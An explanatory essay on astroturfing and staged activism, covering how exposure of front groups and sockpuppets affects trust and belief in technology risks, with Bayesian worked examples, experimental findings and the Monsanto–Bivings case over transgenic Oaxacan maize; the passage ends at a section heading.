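# How staged and astroturfed activism affects the credibility of technology risk concerns

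## What astroturfing is and what its exposure can change

Astroturfing means hiding the sponsor of a campaign so that it looks like the spontaneous action of ordinary people. A company that wants to stop a law might write letters for voters to sign, fund a citizens' association that never mentions the company, or hire people to hold placards outside a parliament. Disputes about the risks of new technology are well suited to astroturfing because few people can check for themselves whether a crop, a power station or a piece of software is dangerous, so they take their cue from whether people who seem like them are alarmed or calm. Exposure, the public revelation that someone staged a campaign or secretly paid for it, removes that cue. Its other effects are less clear. Audiences may blame only the sponsor, become suspicious of every activist, or decide that the danger was invented too.

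Astroturfing is older than the term. Around 1910, a publication called *The Cup-Campaigner* urged Americans to stop sharing drinking cups and switch to disposable paper ones for hygiene. Its publisher, Hugh Moore, was a founder of the company that became Dixie Cup, and he also handed out instructions on how to press local politicians for the change, as Henrie and Gilde (2019) recount in *An Examination of the Impact of Astroturfing on Nationalism*. Moore stood to profit from the switch, but he was also right about the hygiene, since shared cups do spread disease.

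### The word

AstroTurf is a brand of artificial grass named after the Houston Astrodome, the stadium that installed it for the 1966 baseball season. The word's political use plays on "grass roots", which was already the usual American phrase for politics that starts with ordinary people. The earliest example that the etymology site Word Histories gives in *'Astroturf'* (2021) dates from June 1972, when the writer Sam Smith mocked that year's Democratic presidential contenders for presenting themselves as populists, calling them salesmen "hawking Astroturf".

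The best-remembered story about the term dates from 1985, when the insurance industry was fighting proposals to tax employees' fringe benefits and the growing value of life insurance policies. The industry spent more than $5 million and generated 1.6 million pieces of mail to lawmakers. Lloyd Bentsen, a Democratic senator from Texas, received a pile of cards and letters. On 7 August, The Washington Post quoted him as saying that a fellow from Texas "can tell the difference between grass roots and Astro Turf" and that this was "generated mail". He was complaining that the industry had prompted the letters, not that it had invented the people who sent them.

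In *Inauthentic Authenticity*, a review of research on astroturfing, Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026) repeat a later version of the story in which the letters came from opponents of an alcohol tax, though they leave open whether it is accurate. The 1985 newspaper text shows that the letters were about insurance. In *Astroturf (Astroturfing)*, the etymologist Barry Popik says only that Bentsen possibly coined the political use of the term, and finds "astroturfing" in print by 1993.

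### How sponsors hide

A front group looks independent but is set up or run by an undisclosed sponsor. Citizens for Fire Safety, which campaigned in the United States for flame-retardant chemicals in furniture, said its supporters included fire marshals, scientists and representatives of low-income communities. In 2012 the Chicago Tribune revealed that the makers of the chemicals were behind it.

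In a staged protest, the participants are acting or working for hire, and they do not disclose the purpose. When Time Warner Cable dropped the arts channel Ovation, a public affairs firm working for the channel advertised for people to attend a rally in the name of Citizens for Access to the Arts. The pay was $20 an hour for just under an hour, and the advertisement told recruits not to talk to the press about attending or being paid.

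Online, one person can pose as many by running sockpuppets, accounts that each appear to belong to an independent person. A false-flag account is a sockpuppet that poses as a member of the opposing side in order to discredit it, such as an invented environmentalist who calls for violence. Exposing a false-flag account should help the side it impersonated. Once readers learn that an opponent wrote the posts, that side should regain whatever standing it lost because of them. Undisclosed influencer payments involve real people instead of invented ones. Someone with a real following passes on a message, perhaps sincerely, without saying that a sponsor paid for it.

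All of these devices avoid triggering the audience's scepticism. The persuasion knowledge model, a theory from marketing research, holds that people grow sceptical when they notice that a speaker is trying to persuade them and why. Henrie and Gilde apply it to politics, arguing that if the sponsor can hide the motive, the audience won't notice it and grow sceptical.

### Funded is not the same as fake

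In *Grassroots for Hire* (2014), the sociologist Edward Walker studied firms that organise public participation for paying clients. Using trade directories, he identified 712 such consultancies active in the United States at some point between 1990 and 2004. He then surveyed those still operating and interviewed people at twenty firms. Nearly 40 per cent of the Fortune 500 appeared on at least one consultancy's client list. In an earlier newspaper article, *Grass-Roots Mobilization, by Corporate America* (2012), Walker put the trade at $1 billion a year.

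These firms mostly find people who already agree with the client, or would if asked, and make it easy for them to speak up. The book's first chapter, *Grassroots from the top down*, opens with Dawn Connor, who was training as a veterinary technician at a for-profit college in Wisconsin. In 2010 the US Department of Education proposed to cut off federal loans and grants to colleges where most graduates left with debts they could not comfortably repay. Connor liked her college and went to Washington to defend it. She helped lead Students for Academic Choice, which collected some 32,000 signatures against the rule. Connor acknowledged that the idea for the group came from the colleges. The group took shape at their trade association's lobbying day, and the association supplied its website and first resources.

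Earlier drafts of the rule would have penalised 16 per cent of for-profit colleges, and the final version about 5 per cent. The industry was also spending millions on lobbying, so nobody can say how much the students contributed to the change. It is also hard to say whether the group was fake. Its members were real people who had their own stake in the outcome and meant what they said, but outsiders could not readily see who had brought them together.

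In an interview with the political scientist Henry Farrell, Walker named three features that make a campaign astroturf: heavy incentives for taking part, a hidden sponsor, and forgery or misrepresentation. Any of the three can occur without the others. Incentives are the weakest ground for the charge, because ordinary advocacy groups also reward members for turning up, though seldom in cash. Walker calls the idea of spontaneous, unfunded grassroots action something of a myth, since effective organising needs money, staff and some structure. Most scholarly definitions therefore focus on concealment, although federal law does not require American advocacy groups to disclose their donors either, as the consultants Walker interviewed pointed out.

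Alloing and colleagues ask separately whether the public on show is authentic and whether the organisation behind it is sincere, which they judge largely by its openness. A fake campaign fails both tests, while a real campaign with hidden funding fails only the second. Opponents can also call a real campaign fake, and the word "astroturf" was used this way early on. In 1988 builders in San Diego fought a ballot initiative to limit growth, and boasted of a grassroots effort with 3,700 workers, an unknown number of them paid temporaries. Peter Navarro, an adviser to the citizens' group on the other side, replied, "That's not grass-roots, it's Astroturf." He may have been partly right, but an outsider could not tell without knowing how many of the 3,700 were paid.

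Commercial interests and sincere believers often support the same cause. The regulation scholar Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for coalitions like the one behind laws that close bars on Sundays, which Baptists support on moral grounds and bootleggers support because they gain customers. Walker remarked in his 2012 article that businesses often have to manufacture their own Baptists. In *The Industry Behind Turbotax’s Astroturfing*, Walker (2014) gave the example of Intuit, which sells tax software and opposed a plan to spare Americans from filing returns. Consultants working for Intuit and its allies recruited religious leaders and officials of the civil rights organisation NAACP to argue that the change would hurt disadvantaged people. Whether it would have done so depends on the tax policy itself, not on whether consultants were paid to promote the argument.

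Walker thinks outright fakery is bad strategy as well as bad conduct. Working Families for Wal-Mart, a group from about 2005, misrepresented its funding, which came only from Wal-Mart. He told Farrell that watchdogs or opponents very often expose such efforts and leave the campaign worse off than when it began. He may well be right, but the record doesn't include fakes that nobody exposed. Walker also allows that deceptive campaigns sometimes work, since they let a politician side with an interest while appearing to answer to constituents.

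Having real participants does not make a campaign representative. Consultants need numbers, so they approach the people most likely to say yes, who tend to be strong partisans with a history of political activity. The 32,000 signatures show that 32,000 people would sign when asked, but they are weak evidence of how many students were worried beforehand, which a regulator might want to know.

### Four things that exposure can damage

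Exposing an astroturfed campaign could most obviously damage the sponsor's reputation, though the sponsor may have little to lose. Tobacco firms backed an American group, the National Smokers' Alliance, in the 1990s, and news of their involvement probably made few people think worse of the firms.

The exposed group may have had a good reputation and members who joined in good faith. A student like Connor can lose credibility because of other people's decision about disclosure. The loss of trust can also spread to activists who had no part in the deception, an effect called spillover. Walker and Le (2022) report in *Poisoning the Well* that astroturfing harms trust in advocacy organisations.

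Finally, exposure can change belief in the underlying concern, which is the claim about a technology's risk that the campaign took up. Whether that claim is true doesn't depend on who repeats it, and someone can despise the sponsor and distrust the group yet still think the chemical causes cancer. If exposure does affect belief in the claim, the direction depends on which side the campaign took. Exposure may make the risk look smaller if the sponsor was raising alarm about a rival's product, or greater if it was calming alarm about its own. A campaign for flame retardants raises one alarm and calms another, since it plays up the danger of fire and plays down the danger of the chemicals.

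### When the origin of a claim is evidence

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief true or false merely by where it came from. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), an essay on the Blog of the APA, credits the term to the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. Its example is the argument that smoking bans must be bad because Nazi Germany had one. Overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful, whatever the Nazis' policy was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes a close relative, the circumstantial ad hominem, in which someone rejects a position because it suits the speaker's interests. Its example is an industrialist's study showing that a factory's pollution is within the law. The study may be sound even though it serves the industrialist's interests.

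It would be foolish to ignore a belief's origins altogether. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, the philosopher Kevin Klement (2002) explains when they matter. If a belief came from a reliable process, such as good eyesight in daylight, that is a reason to think it true. If the process was unreliable, that reason disappears, but the belief could still be true. Klement's example is the magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and so is right half the time. Only an "anti-reliable" process, which produces falsehoods much more often than truths, gives grounds for believing the opposite, and Klement thinks such processes are rare.

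People often infer danger from protest, reasoning that so many residents would not be marching about their water if nothing were wrong. Klement calls this kind of inference a self-referential abductive argument, one that treats the truth of a belief as the best explanation of why people hold it. A legitimate reply is to offer a better explanation, and "a competitor paid them to march" is a very good one. It defeats the argument from the march but does not show that the water is clean.

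*Genetic Fallacy*, on the site Fallacy Files, distinguishes testimony from argument. A liar's testimony deserves little credit, but an argument is as good as its premises and logic, whoever makes it. So if a front group circulates laboratory measurements that can be repeated, others should repeat them, keeping in mind that a sponsor with a stake will have chosen which measurements to circulate. If the group circulates the story of a mother whose child fell ill, and the mother turns out not to exist, the story provides no evidence.

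### How far belief should move

A calculation with invented numbers makes the limits exact. Imagine 1,000 disputes over technologies, in 300 of which the risk is real. Someone who knows nothing more about a given dispute should put the probability of a real risk at 0.30, which is the prior. Suppose that a genuine citizens' group appears with probability 0.6 where the risk is real and 0.2 where it is not, since people sometimes worry over nothing. Genuine groups then appear in 180 of the 300 dangerous cases and 140 of the 700 harmless ones. Of the 320 disputes with a group, 180 involve a real risk, so seeing a group should raise belief to about 0.56. In the form of Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability on new evidence:

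P(real | group) = (0.30 × 0.6) / (0.30 × 0.6 + 0.70 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56

Now a journalist shows that the group was fake. How belief should change depends on which disputes sponsors choose for their fakes. Suppose they create a fake group in one dispute out of ten, regardless of whether the risk is real or a genuine group exists. Then 30 of the 100 fakes concern real risks, and belief should return to 0.30. It should not go lower, because the group never carried any information about the risk, and exposure only cancels credit that people gave it by mistake. A person who drops to 0.10 because "the whole thing was staged" commits the genetic fallacy and ends up 0.20 too low.

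Exposing a fake group can justify lowering belief in a risk below the prior if sponsors fake groups only where no genuine one exists. Genuine groups are absent from 120 of the dangerous cases and 560 of the harmless ones. An exposed fake means the dispute is one of those 680, so the chance of a real risk is 120 in 680, or about 0.18. Under this assumption, fake groups are anti-reliable in Klement's sense. But the evidence against the risk is that nobody worried unprompted, and the sponsor's dishonesty matters only because it reveals this. The inference fails if sponsors also create fakes alongside genuine groups, perhaps because they want a spokesman they can control.

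Learning that real people had hidden funding should lower an observer's belief only part of the way. Suppose the money helps sincere people form groups that would not otherwise exist, raising the probability of a group from 0.6 to 0.8 when the technology is dangerous and from 0.2 to 0.4 when it is harmless. A group, funded or not, then appears in 240 of the 300 dangerous cases and 280 of the 700 harmless ones, so seeing one supports a belief of about 0.46. An observer who learns about the money should lower their belief from 0.56 to 0.46, which is still well above the starting 0.30.

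Astroturfing makes genuine activists less persuasive even when nobody exposes it. Suppose fake groups appear in 40 per cent of cases, whether or not the danger is real, and observers can't tell them from genuine ones. Of 300 dangerous cases, 180 have a genuine group and 48 of the other 120 have only a fake, or 228 in all. Of 700 harmless cases, 140 have a genuine group and 224 of the other 560 have only a fake, or 364 in all. Seeing a group therefore raises a reasonable observer's belief in the danger from 0.30 to only 228 in 592, or about 0.39. Without the fakes, it would have risen to 0.56. An honest group has lost most of its power to persuade, and only a credible way of proving itself genuine would restore it.

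An accusation without proof has a similar effect. If fakes are again rare and equally likely either way, an observer who thinks a charge of fakery is as likely to be true as false should settle halfway between 0.30 and 0.56, at about 0.43. The accusation has then taken away half of what the group achieved.

These calculations treat the group as the only evidence. Suppose the observer has also read a body of independent research that is 100 times more likely to exist if the risk is real than if it is not. The observer's belief that the risk is real is then about 0.98 before any group appears. Even in the worst case, where exposing the fake group reveals that no genuine group ever formed, that belief falls only to about 0.96. A toxicologist who knows the studies therefore has almost no reason to change her mind when a protest turns out to be staged, while someone who knew of the subject only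 through the protest has good reason to, though only by as much as the calculations support.

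## Experiments on what people believe after a front group is exposed

According to the calculations above, exposing a fake group should usually return people's view of the risk to where it stood before the group appeared, and no lower. Experimenters can test whether people respond this way by showing volunteers a campaign, revealing the sponsor and comparing their answers before and after. Researchers can rarely make this comparison in real scandals, because they don't know in advance which campaign a journalist will expose. Most experimenters, though, have asked volunteers only how much they trust the group or company behind a campaign, not what they then think about the issue.

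### A press release and then its exposure

Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, followed 204 students at three universities in the American Midwest through four weekly sessions. They knew of no earlier study of whether front groups sway the public. They chose three real organisations with public-spirited names. The National Wetlands Coalition opposed federal limits on developing wetlands, Citizens for Better Medicare opposed federal control of drug prices, and Keep America Beautiful favoured voluntary clean-ups over laws against litter. The researchers picked one actual sponsor of each group to name: Exxon-Mobil for the wetlands group, Merck for the Medicare group and Pepsi-Cola for Keep America Beautiful.

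In the first week the students gave their opinions, and the researchers assigned each student an issue on which they already favoured government action. In the second week some students read a warning about front groups, and the rest read an unrelated magazine column. In the third week everyone read a press release of about 440 words, which the researchers had written from the front group's own website. In the fourth week everyone read a news story of about the same length that named the sponsor and explained the group's real aims. The students rated the issue, the group and the sponsor in the first, third and fourth weeks, on scales from 1 to 7. "Citizenship" in the table below is a general judgement of an organisation's character.

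| Average rating | Before the campaign | After the press release | After exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for government action | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| Front group's reputation | 4.57 | 4.87 | 3.94 |
| Front group's credibility | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Front group's citizenship | 4.76 | 5.12 | 3.99 |
| Sponsor's reputation | 5.08 | 5.23 | 4.55 |
| Sponsor's credibility | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |
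| Sponsor's citizenship | 5.01 | 4.91 | 4.39 |

After the press release, support for government action fell by about a quarter of a point and the front group's ratings rose. After the news story, support climbed back almost to its starting level, but the group's ratings dropped well below where they had started. So did the ratings of the sponsor, which the students had not connected with the campaign until then. The fall in support after the press release accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the students' answers, while the damage to the group after exposure accounts for between 21 and 36 per cent, depending on the scale. On the "image" scale, which covers whether an organisation looks successful, innovative and well managed, both the groups and the sponsors ended about where they had begun. The students seem to have thought the companies less honest but no less competent.

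On average, people responded much as they should. They blamed the deceivers and dropped the support they had given to the front group's case, but they did not punish the deceivers by becoming less favorable to that case than they were before hearing it.

Only the students who read the warning in the second week fully recovered their average score after the news story. The 88 unwarned students began at 5.51, fell to 5.13 after the press release and recovered only to 5.27 after the news story. The 116 warned students began at 5.62, fell to 5.45 and ended at 5.70. Pfau and colleagues conclude that exposure "totally negates the influence of front-group campaigns", which is roughly true of all the students taken together. But the public seldom gets a warning, and nearly two-thirds of the unwarned students' drop remained after exposure. The researchers did not test whether that remaining gap could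 be due to chance.

The study also had no comparison group that read the press release but not the news story. Some of the recovery might have happened anyway, as the students forgot the press release. The earlier fall in scores is uncertain too, because the researchers had picked each student's issue partly because the student scored high on it. People who score high once tend to score a little lower the next time, whatever they read in between.

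Pfau and colleagues attribute the pattern to how little most people follow public policy. Someone who barely follows wetlands law may judge a message by something like the name "National Wetlands Coalition", and psychologists have found that opinions formed this way are easy to reverse. If that is right, exposing the front group should work better on people who relied on the name than on people who read the arguments and found them convincing.

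### Naming the funder from the start

In 2011 Charles Cho and colleagues came closer to measuring belief in a risk, because they asked students how certain they were about the causes of global warming. DeSmog, a website that tracks climate misinformation, describes the experiment in *The Science of Astroturfing*. The researchers built several versions of a website for an invented organisation called Climate Clarity and tested them on more than 200 undergraduates. Some versions drew on real grassroots sites and had pages headed "Why act now?" and "Get involved!". Others drew on real astroturf sites and had pages headed "Myths/facts" and "Scientific references". Each version named donations, Exxon Mobil or a body called the Conservation Heritage Fund as its source of funding, or gave no funding information.

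Students found the astroturf messages less trustworthy overall, but those who read them still came away less certain about the science and more doubtful that humans cause global warming. The messages had the most effect on students who cared least about the issue, which fits Pfau and colleagues' explanation. Naming the funder made no significant difference to students' views.

So a reader can distrust a source and still absorb its claims. This is less irrational than it sounds, because the site offered arguments as well as testimony. To reject the "myths" and "facts", the students would have needed to know what was wrong with them, which they could not learn from the name Exxon Mobil.

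The experiment is weaker evidence about astroturfing itself. The astroturf and grassroots versions made different claims about the climate, so the difference in certainty shows that sceptical content raises doubt, but not that posing as a citizens' group adds to the effect. The same pages might have raised as much doubt if an oil company had published them under its own name. The sample was also small for a finding of no effect. If the researchers divided the students evenly among the four funding versions, about fifty read each one. A comparison between two groups of that size reliably detects only differences larger than about half a standard deviation, so it could have missed a modest effect of naming Exxon Mobil.

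Another objection, from DeSmog, is that the researchers gave the students very little information. It is unclear what the name Exxon Mobil meant to them, whereas journalists and bloggers who reveal a front group's funding usually explain the connection at length and with some outrage. The 2007 experiment supports this objection, because students there read a whole news story about the group's real purpose and support for regulation recovered at least in part. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the matter, but a sponsor's name in small print is probably a much weaker remedy than a report explaining what the sponsor wanted.

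*Risk Too Much to Gain Too Little*, a master's thesis by Andreu Perez (2018), compared telling readers about a sponsor at the outset with revealing it afterwards. Andreu Perez recruited 508 American adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had each read two texts from real campaigns. In one, a professor speaking for the Energy Balance Network, which Coca-Cola had paid to create, argued that exercise matters for health and that junk food and sugary drinks do not. The other came from Walmarting Across America, a blog in which travellers who slept in Walmart car parks praised the company that was secretly paying them. About a third of the participants read only the texts, another third then read a report revealing the sponsor, and the rest saw a notice of sponsorship with the texts.

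The participants then rated each company's credibility and their attitude towards the brand, and said whether they would buy from it and whether they would speak well or ill of it. None of these questions concerned the underlying claim, even though the Coca-Cola text was about a health risk. Asking whether sugary drinks make people fat would have tested whether exposure weakened belief in the professor's argument or only lowered opinions of Coca-Cola.

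### Whether distrust spreads

The largest worry for honest activists is spillover, where exposing a front group also damages trust in groups that had no part in the deception. Measuring it requires asking about one of those uninvolved groups and comparing people who have heard about the deception with people who have not. Pfau and colleagues asked only about the front group and its sponsor.

Lock and Seele (2017), in *The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity*, compared a fake campaign with a genuine one, starting from a Swiss case. Before a 2013 referendum on banning large signing bonuses and pay-offs for executives, a student job agency advertised at the University of Zurich for people to oppose the ban online. Recruits were to open e-mail accounts under unsuspicious names, pose as "critical citizens" and comment on newspaper articles. The agency was working for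 the public relations firm that led the campaign of Economiesuisse, the country's main business association. Economiesuisse denied any involvement, and the firm's co-owner said he and the agency's head had acted on their own initiative.

Lock and Seele moved the story to an invented country, Ikmania, and gave it to business students at a German university. Other students read a version in which a pro-business student association joined the business lobby in arguing the same case. Of 220 students, 82 gave usable answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the organisation was 2.82 for the astroturf story and 3.58 for the grassroots one, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally considered large. Authenticity scores were 3.30 and 3.74, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Asked what first came to mind, readers of the astroturf story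 wrote about money and manipulation, while those of the grassroots story mostly made general remarks about managers' pay.

Even the genuine campaign scored below the middle of the scale, and Lock and Seele suggest that astroturfing may have tainted grassroots lobbying in general. Their experiment cannot show this, because the students who read the grassroots version read nothing about fakery. They read about a business lobby campaigning to protect executives' bonuses, which may be enough to explain the low trust. Lock and Seele also found that students who thought such practices were common trusted the organisation less, and that this belief accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in trust. Hearing of many fakes may make people suspicious, but people who already distrust lobbyists will also tend to assume that they cheat often. The researchers asked about frequency after asking about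 trust.

Sociologists who study social movements generally hold that people trust advocacy organisations to be authentic agents of their constituents. Walker and Le conclude that astroturfing harms this trust in these organisations as a class. Their conclusion does not cover belief in the risks those organisations warn about.

Some spillover to other groups is also reasonable, and how much depends on what a person already knew. Someone who has come across ten campaign groups, one of them fake, might guess that any new group has a 10 per cent chance of being fake. If another fake is exposed, the count becomes two in eleven, and the guess should rise to about 18 per cent. For someone who has dealt with a hundred groups, ten of them fake, the same exposure makes the count eleven in 101, and the guess should rise only to about 11 per cent. A newcomer to a dispute can therefore reasonably become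 noticeably warier of every group, while a regulator or specialist reporter has little reason to. Both should adjust somewhat less than this if journalists mostly investigate groups that already look suspicious, because exposed fakes are then a poor sample of groups in general.

### Forged comments and apparent majorities

Sockpuppets work differently from front groups with respectable names. A comment under a news article gives readers both an argument and a small piece of evidence that ordinary people agree with it. The communication researchers Thomas Zerback and Florian Töpfl studied these two effects separately, using pro-Russian comments.

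In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2020) showed forged comments to 2,353 people to test whether the comments changed readers' own opinions and how sure they were of them. EU vs Disinfo, the European Union's project against Russian disinformation, summarises the research as finding that forged comments can change readers' political opinions. In *Forged Examples as Disinformation*, Zerback and Töpfl (2021) studied what readers believed other people thought. They placed forged comments beneath news items on the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal, Syria's use of toxic gas, and the manipulation of the 2016 American election. A few comments were enough to shift readers' sense of public opinion in the direction the forger would want.

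Exposure should cancel the second effect completely, because comments from people who do not exist are no evidence of what people think. The argument in a comment may still stay with the reader, as it seems to have done with readers of Climate Clarity. None of the three topics is a technology, but as in disputes about technological risk, almost no reader can check the facts firsthand. The question of Skripal's poisoning also has a right answer, so these results are closer to belief in an underlying concern than ratings of a company's reputation are.

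### Warning people beforehand

Inoculation means warning people about a manipulation technique before they meet it, so that it works less well on them. It is attractive because most people who see a fake campaign will never read the report that exposes it. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. A standard inoculation message first makes people feel that their opinion is open to attack, then gives them weak versions of the attacking arguments, with replies.

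Researchers distinguish two kinds of reply. A "refutational-same" message answers the arguments that people will later meet, so its writer must know in advance what the astroturfer will argue. A "refutational-different" message answers other arguments, or describes the general trick, in the hope that people will generalise.

The 2007 experiment used a general warning, a press release headed "Beware of Groups that Seek to Mislead". It described how common front groups are and how they deceive, without mentioning wetlands, drug prices or litter. Pfau and colleagues attributed it to Citizens for Corporate Responsibility, a group they had made up. The warned students produced more and stronger counterarguments than the unwarned ones. After the front group's press release, support for government action was 5.45 among warned students and 5.13 among unwarned students. After the exposure story, it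 was 5.70 and 5.27.

These gains are modest, accounting for 2 to 3 per cent of the variation. The evidence for the earlier one is also weaker than Pfau and colleagues state. They report p < 0.01, but their test statistic (F = 3.75) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.054 on the usual two-sided test. The later gain is statistically solid. It appeared two weeks after the warning, but the students had just read a news story confirming what the warning had told them.

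The warning made students resist the front group's message but did not lower their opinion of the group itself, so they may not have recognised it as one of the groups they had been reading about. Inoculation of this sort may work mainly by strengthening opinions that people already hold. If so, it would make them just as resistant to an honest group's arguments. Pfau and colleagues could not check this, because none of their students read a message from a genuine citizens' group. A better experiment would include both kinds of group and measure whether warned people become better at telling them apart.

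Later work has not settled whether general warnings help. According to the dissertation *Building Resistance to Front Group Stealth*, a 2010 experiment by Robertson and colleagues did not reproduce the resistance that Pfau and colleagues found. Boman (2023) cites a 2013 study by Miller and colleagues in which messages given before a stealth group's attack succeeded. Zerback and Töpfl tested three inoculation strategies against forged comments. Only the refutational-same message worked, and its effect was short-lived.

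That result is hard to reconcile with the older literature, from which Pfau and colleagues concluded that general and specific inoculation work equally well. The difference may be that the students in 2007 were defending opinions they already held, on issues the researchers had chosen for that reason, while many readers of a news item about Skripal may have had no settled view. A general caution about manipulation gives such readers nothing specific to rely on. This explanation is a guess, and Zerback and Töpfl's result is safer to plan around, because people reading about a technological risk for the first time also lack a settled view.

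Warning people in advance, called inoculation or "prebunking", can protect companies as well as the public. Boman (2021) ran an online experiment with 965 participants to test whether it would protect an organisation's reputation against astroturf attacks, in which invented critics turn on the organisation. A company facing a staged protest could use such a warning, but so could a company facing a real one. If a general warning makes people resist whatever comes next, a firm could tell the public to expect fake protesters and so blunt the complaints of genuine ones.

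### From the classroom to a public dispute

Much of this evidence comes from students. Pfau and colleagues note that students' political attitudes are less stable than those of older people, so their experiment may overstate the effects of both the campaign and its exposure. Lock and Seele wonder whether their students were unusually critical of lobbying, which would lower trust in both of their stories. More important for disputes about technology, the students were not experts, and we can't infer from business undergraduates' answers how a toxicologist would react to a staged protest.

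Invented organisations also have a drawback. Climate Clarity had no members, local chapters or track record, whereas a real group has supporters who may rally to it after a scandal and opponents who were hoping for one. The researchers in 2007 used real groups, but the students initially rated them between 4.3 and 4.8 out of 7, which looks more like unfamiliarity than loyalty.

Both experiments also measured reactions soon after the exposure. Lock and Seele's students rated the organisation within a single session of about twenty minutes. Pfau and colleagues spread their sessions over a month, but their students still rated the exposed group directly after reading the news story. Their anger may fade, or they may remember the scandal but forget which group was in it. In Pfau's experiment, everyone who had read the press release also read the exposure one week later. Outside the laboratory,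 the exposure may come years after the campaign and reach a different audience, including many people who had never heard of the group until they learned that it was fake. These readers have no earlier trust in the group to lose. If they become less worried about the technology, they are committing the genetic fallacy, and an experiment in which everyone first sees the campaign cannot measure how often that happens.

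Pfau and colleagues, Lock and Seele, and Andreu Perez also all presented the deception to their participants as established fact. In a public dispute, people often hear only that "the protesters are paid", from an opponent who offers no documents. A careful listener who trusted the protesters less because of the accusation would trust them again if it proved false. To test whether people do this, an experiment would need to compare participants who read the accusation without proof, participants who read it with proof, and participants who read it and then learned it was false. The third group matters most for genuine activists, since a false accusation does lasting harm only if people remain somewhat suspicious after the correction.

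## Genetically modified crops: invented citizens and hidden funding

Unlike the volunteers in these experiments, people who followed the argument over genetically modified crops learned about each deception in pieces over months or years, usually alongside a company's denial. A genetically modified, or transgenic, crop carries genes that engineers have inserted from another organism, most often to help the plant survive a weedkiller or resist insects. Critics worry about food safety, the spread of inserted genes to other plants, and the power of the companies that own the seed. Most of the exposures centred on Monsanto, the American company behind many of these crops.

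### Modified genes in Oaxacan maize

In the autumn of 2000, David Quist, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, was in the mountains of Oaxaca, in southern Mexico, preparing to teach farmers how to test seed for genetic modification. He planned to use modified American maize as the positive example and local maize as the negative one, but the local maize kept testing positive, according to *Kernels of Truth* in the East Bay Express.

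Mexico barred the planting of genetically modified maize in 1998. Maize comes from the region, and Oaxaca's farmers still grow landraces, traditional varieties that they maintain by saving and swapping seed. But Mexico kept importing millions of tonnes of American grain for food and animal feed, some of it genetically modified.

Quist and his supervisor, the microbial ecologist Ignacio Chapela, published *Transgenic DNA Introgressed into Traditional Maize Landraces in Oaxaca, Mexico* in *Nature* on 29 November 2001. They claimed that modified genes had got into the landraces. Four of the six local cobs they tested contained the 35S promoter, a stretch of DNA from the cauliflower mosaic virus that engineers use to switch on inserted genes. They also claimed that the inserted DNA had broken up and scattered around the maize genome. This second claim was more alarming, because a gene's effects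 depend partly on where it sits, and scattered fragments might do things that nobody had predicted.

### Mary Murphy and Andura Smetacek

On the day the paper came out, someone signing as "Mary Murphy" wrote about it to AgBioWorld, a mailing list that reached more than 3,000 scientists and was run by C.S. Prakash, a plant geneticist and vocal supporter of modified crops. Murphy pointed out that Chapela was on the board of the Pesticide Action Network, a campaign group, and said this made him "not exactly what you'd call an unbiased writer". "Andura Smetacek" then called Chapela "first and foremost an activist" and falsely claimed that the paper had not been peer-reviewed. The next day, Smetacek asked how much money Chapela took in speaking fees and donations.

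Hundreds of messages followed, some of which repeated or embellished the accusations, and AgBioWorld launched a petition against the paper. This account comes from *The Fake Persuaders* (Monbiot, 2002), a Guardian column that drew on research by the campaigner Jonathan Matthews and the journalist Andy Rowell. They suspected that both names were sockpuppets run by the Bivings Group, a Washington public relations firm that worked for Monsanto.

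An old e-mail linked Murphy to the Bivings Group. Murphy posted from a free webmail account that revealed nothing about its owner, but two years earlier someone had used the same account to send another mailing list a message mocking opponents of biotechnology. The message's header, which most e-mail programs hide, listed the computers that had handled it, including one at Bivings Woodell, part of the group.

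Smetacek claimed to live in London and in New York, but Monbiot found nobody of that name in the electoral rolls, telephone directories or credit records of London or the United States. The messages repeatedly promoted a "Center for Food and Agricultural Research", which seemed to exist only as a website accusing environmentalists of plotting violence. The person who registered the site had the same name as the "director of associations" at Bivings Woodell.

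Bivings said it had never heard of either woman and neither name was an alias of an employee or contractor. Philipkoski (2002), in *A Dust-Up Over GMO Crops*, judged the evidence inconclusive because people can easily alter e-mail headers and the Murphy message was two years old. The message's age could also support Monbiot, because unless someone had altered the copy, a forger would have had to plant the clue long before the maize dispute began. On 7 June 2002 the BBC programme Newsnight reported that Bivings now accepted that one of the e-mails came from someone "working for Bivings" or "clients using our services". The firm still denied running a secret campaign. GMWatch, which campaigns against modified crops, reprinted the broadcast in *Monsanto's PR firm admits involvement in e-mail campaign* (2002) and reasonably objected that the admission left more than sixty other messages from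 the same accounts unexplained.

In November, Monbiot (2002) linked Smetacek to Monsanto itself in *The Covert Biotech War*, reporting that three of the messages, including the earliest, had come from an internet address belonging to a Monsanto server. This is good evidence that someone using Monsanto's computers wrote as Smetacek, but an address identifies only a network, so it doesn't establish who that person was or whether a manager approved. Monbiot added that Monsanto's former director of internet outreach had told a newsletter that he spent time in web discussions of biotechnology, and had singled out AgBioWorld. This makes a company effort more plausible but doesn't prove there was one.

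Smetacek's messages also appeared under a real person's name. The Herald, a Glasgow newspaper, printed a letter accusing Greenpeace of spreading false fears for its own financial gain, and had to pay libel damages. According to a letter from the Ecologist magazine, which The Guardian printed under the heading *Environment in a spin* (2002), the High Court heard that the author was Anthony Trewavas, a professor. Trewavas told the magazine that he had only been circulating material written by Smetacek. If so, Herald readers saw an accusation that seemed to come from a professor but was written by someone who probably didn't exist.

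### What plant scientists objected to

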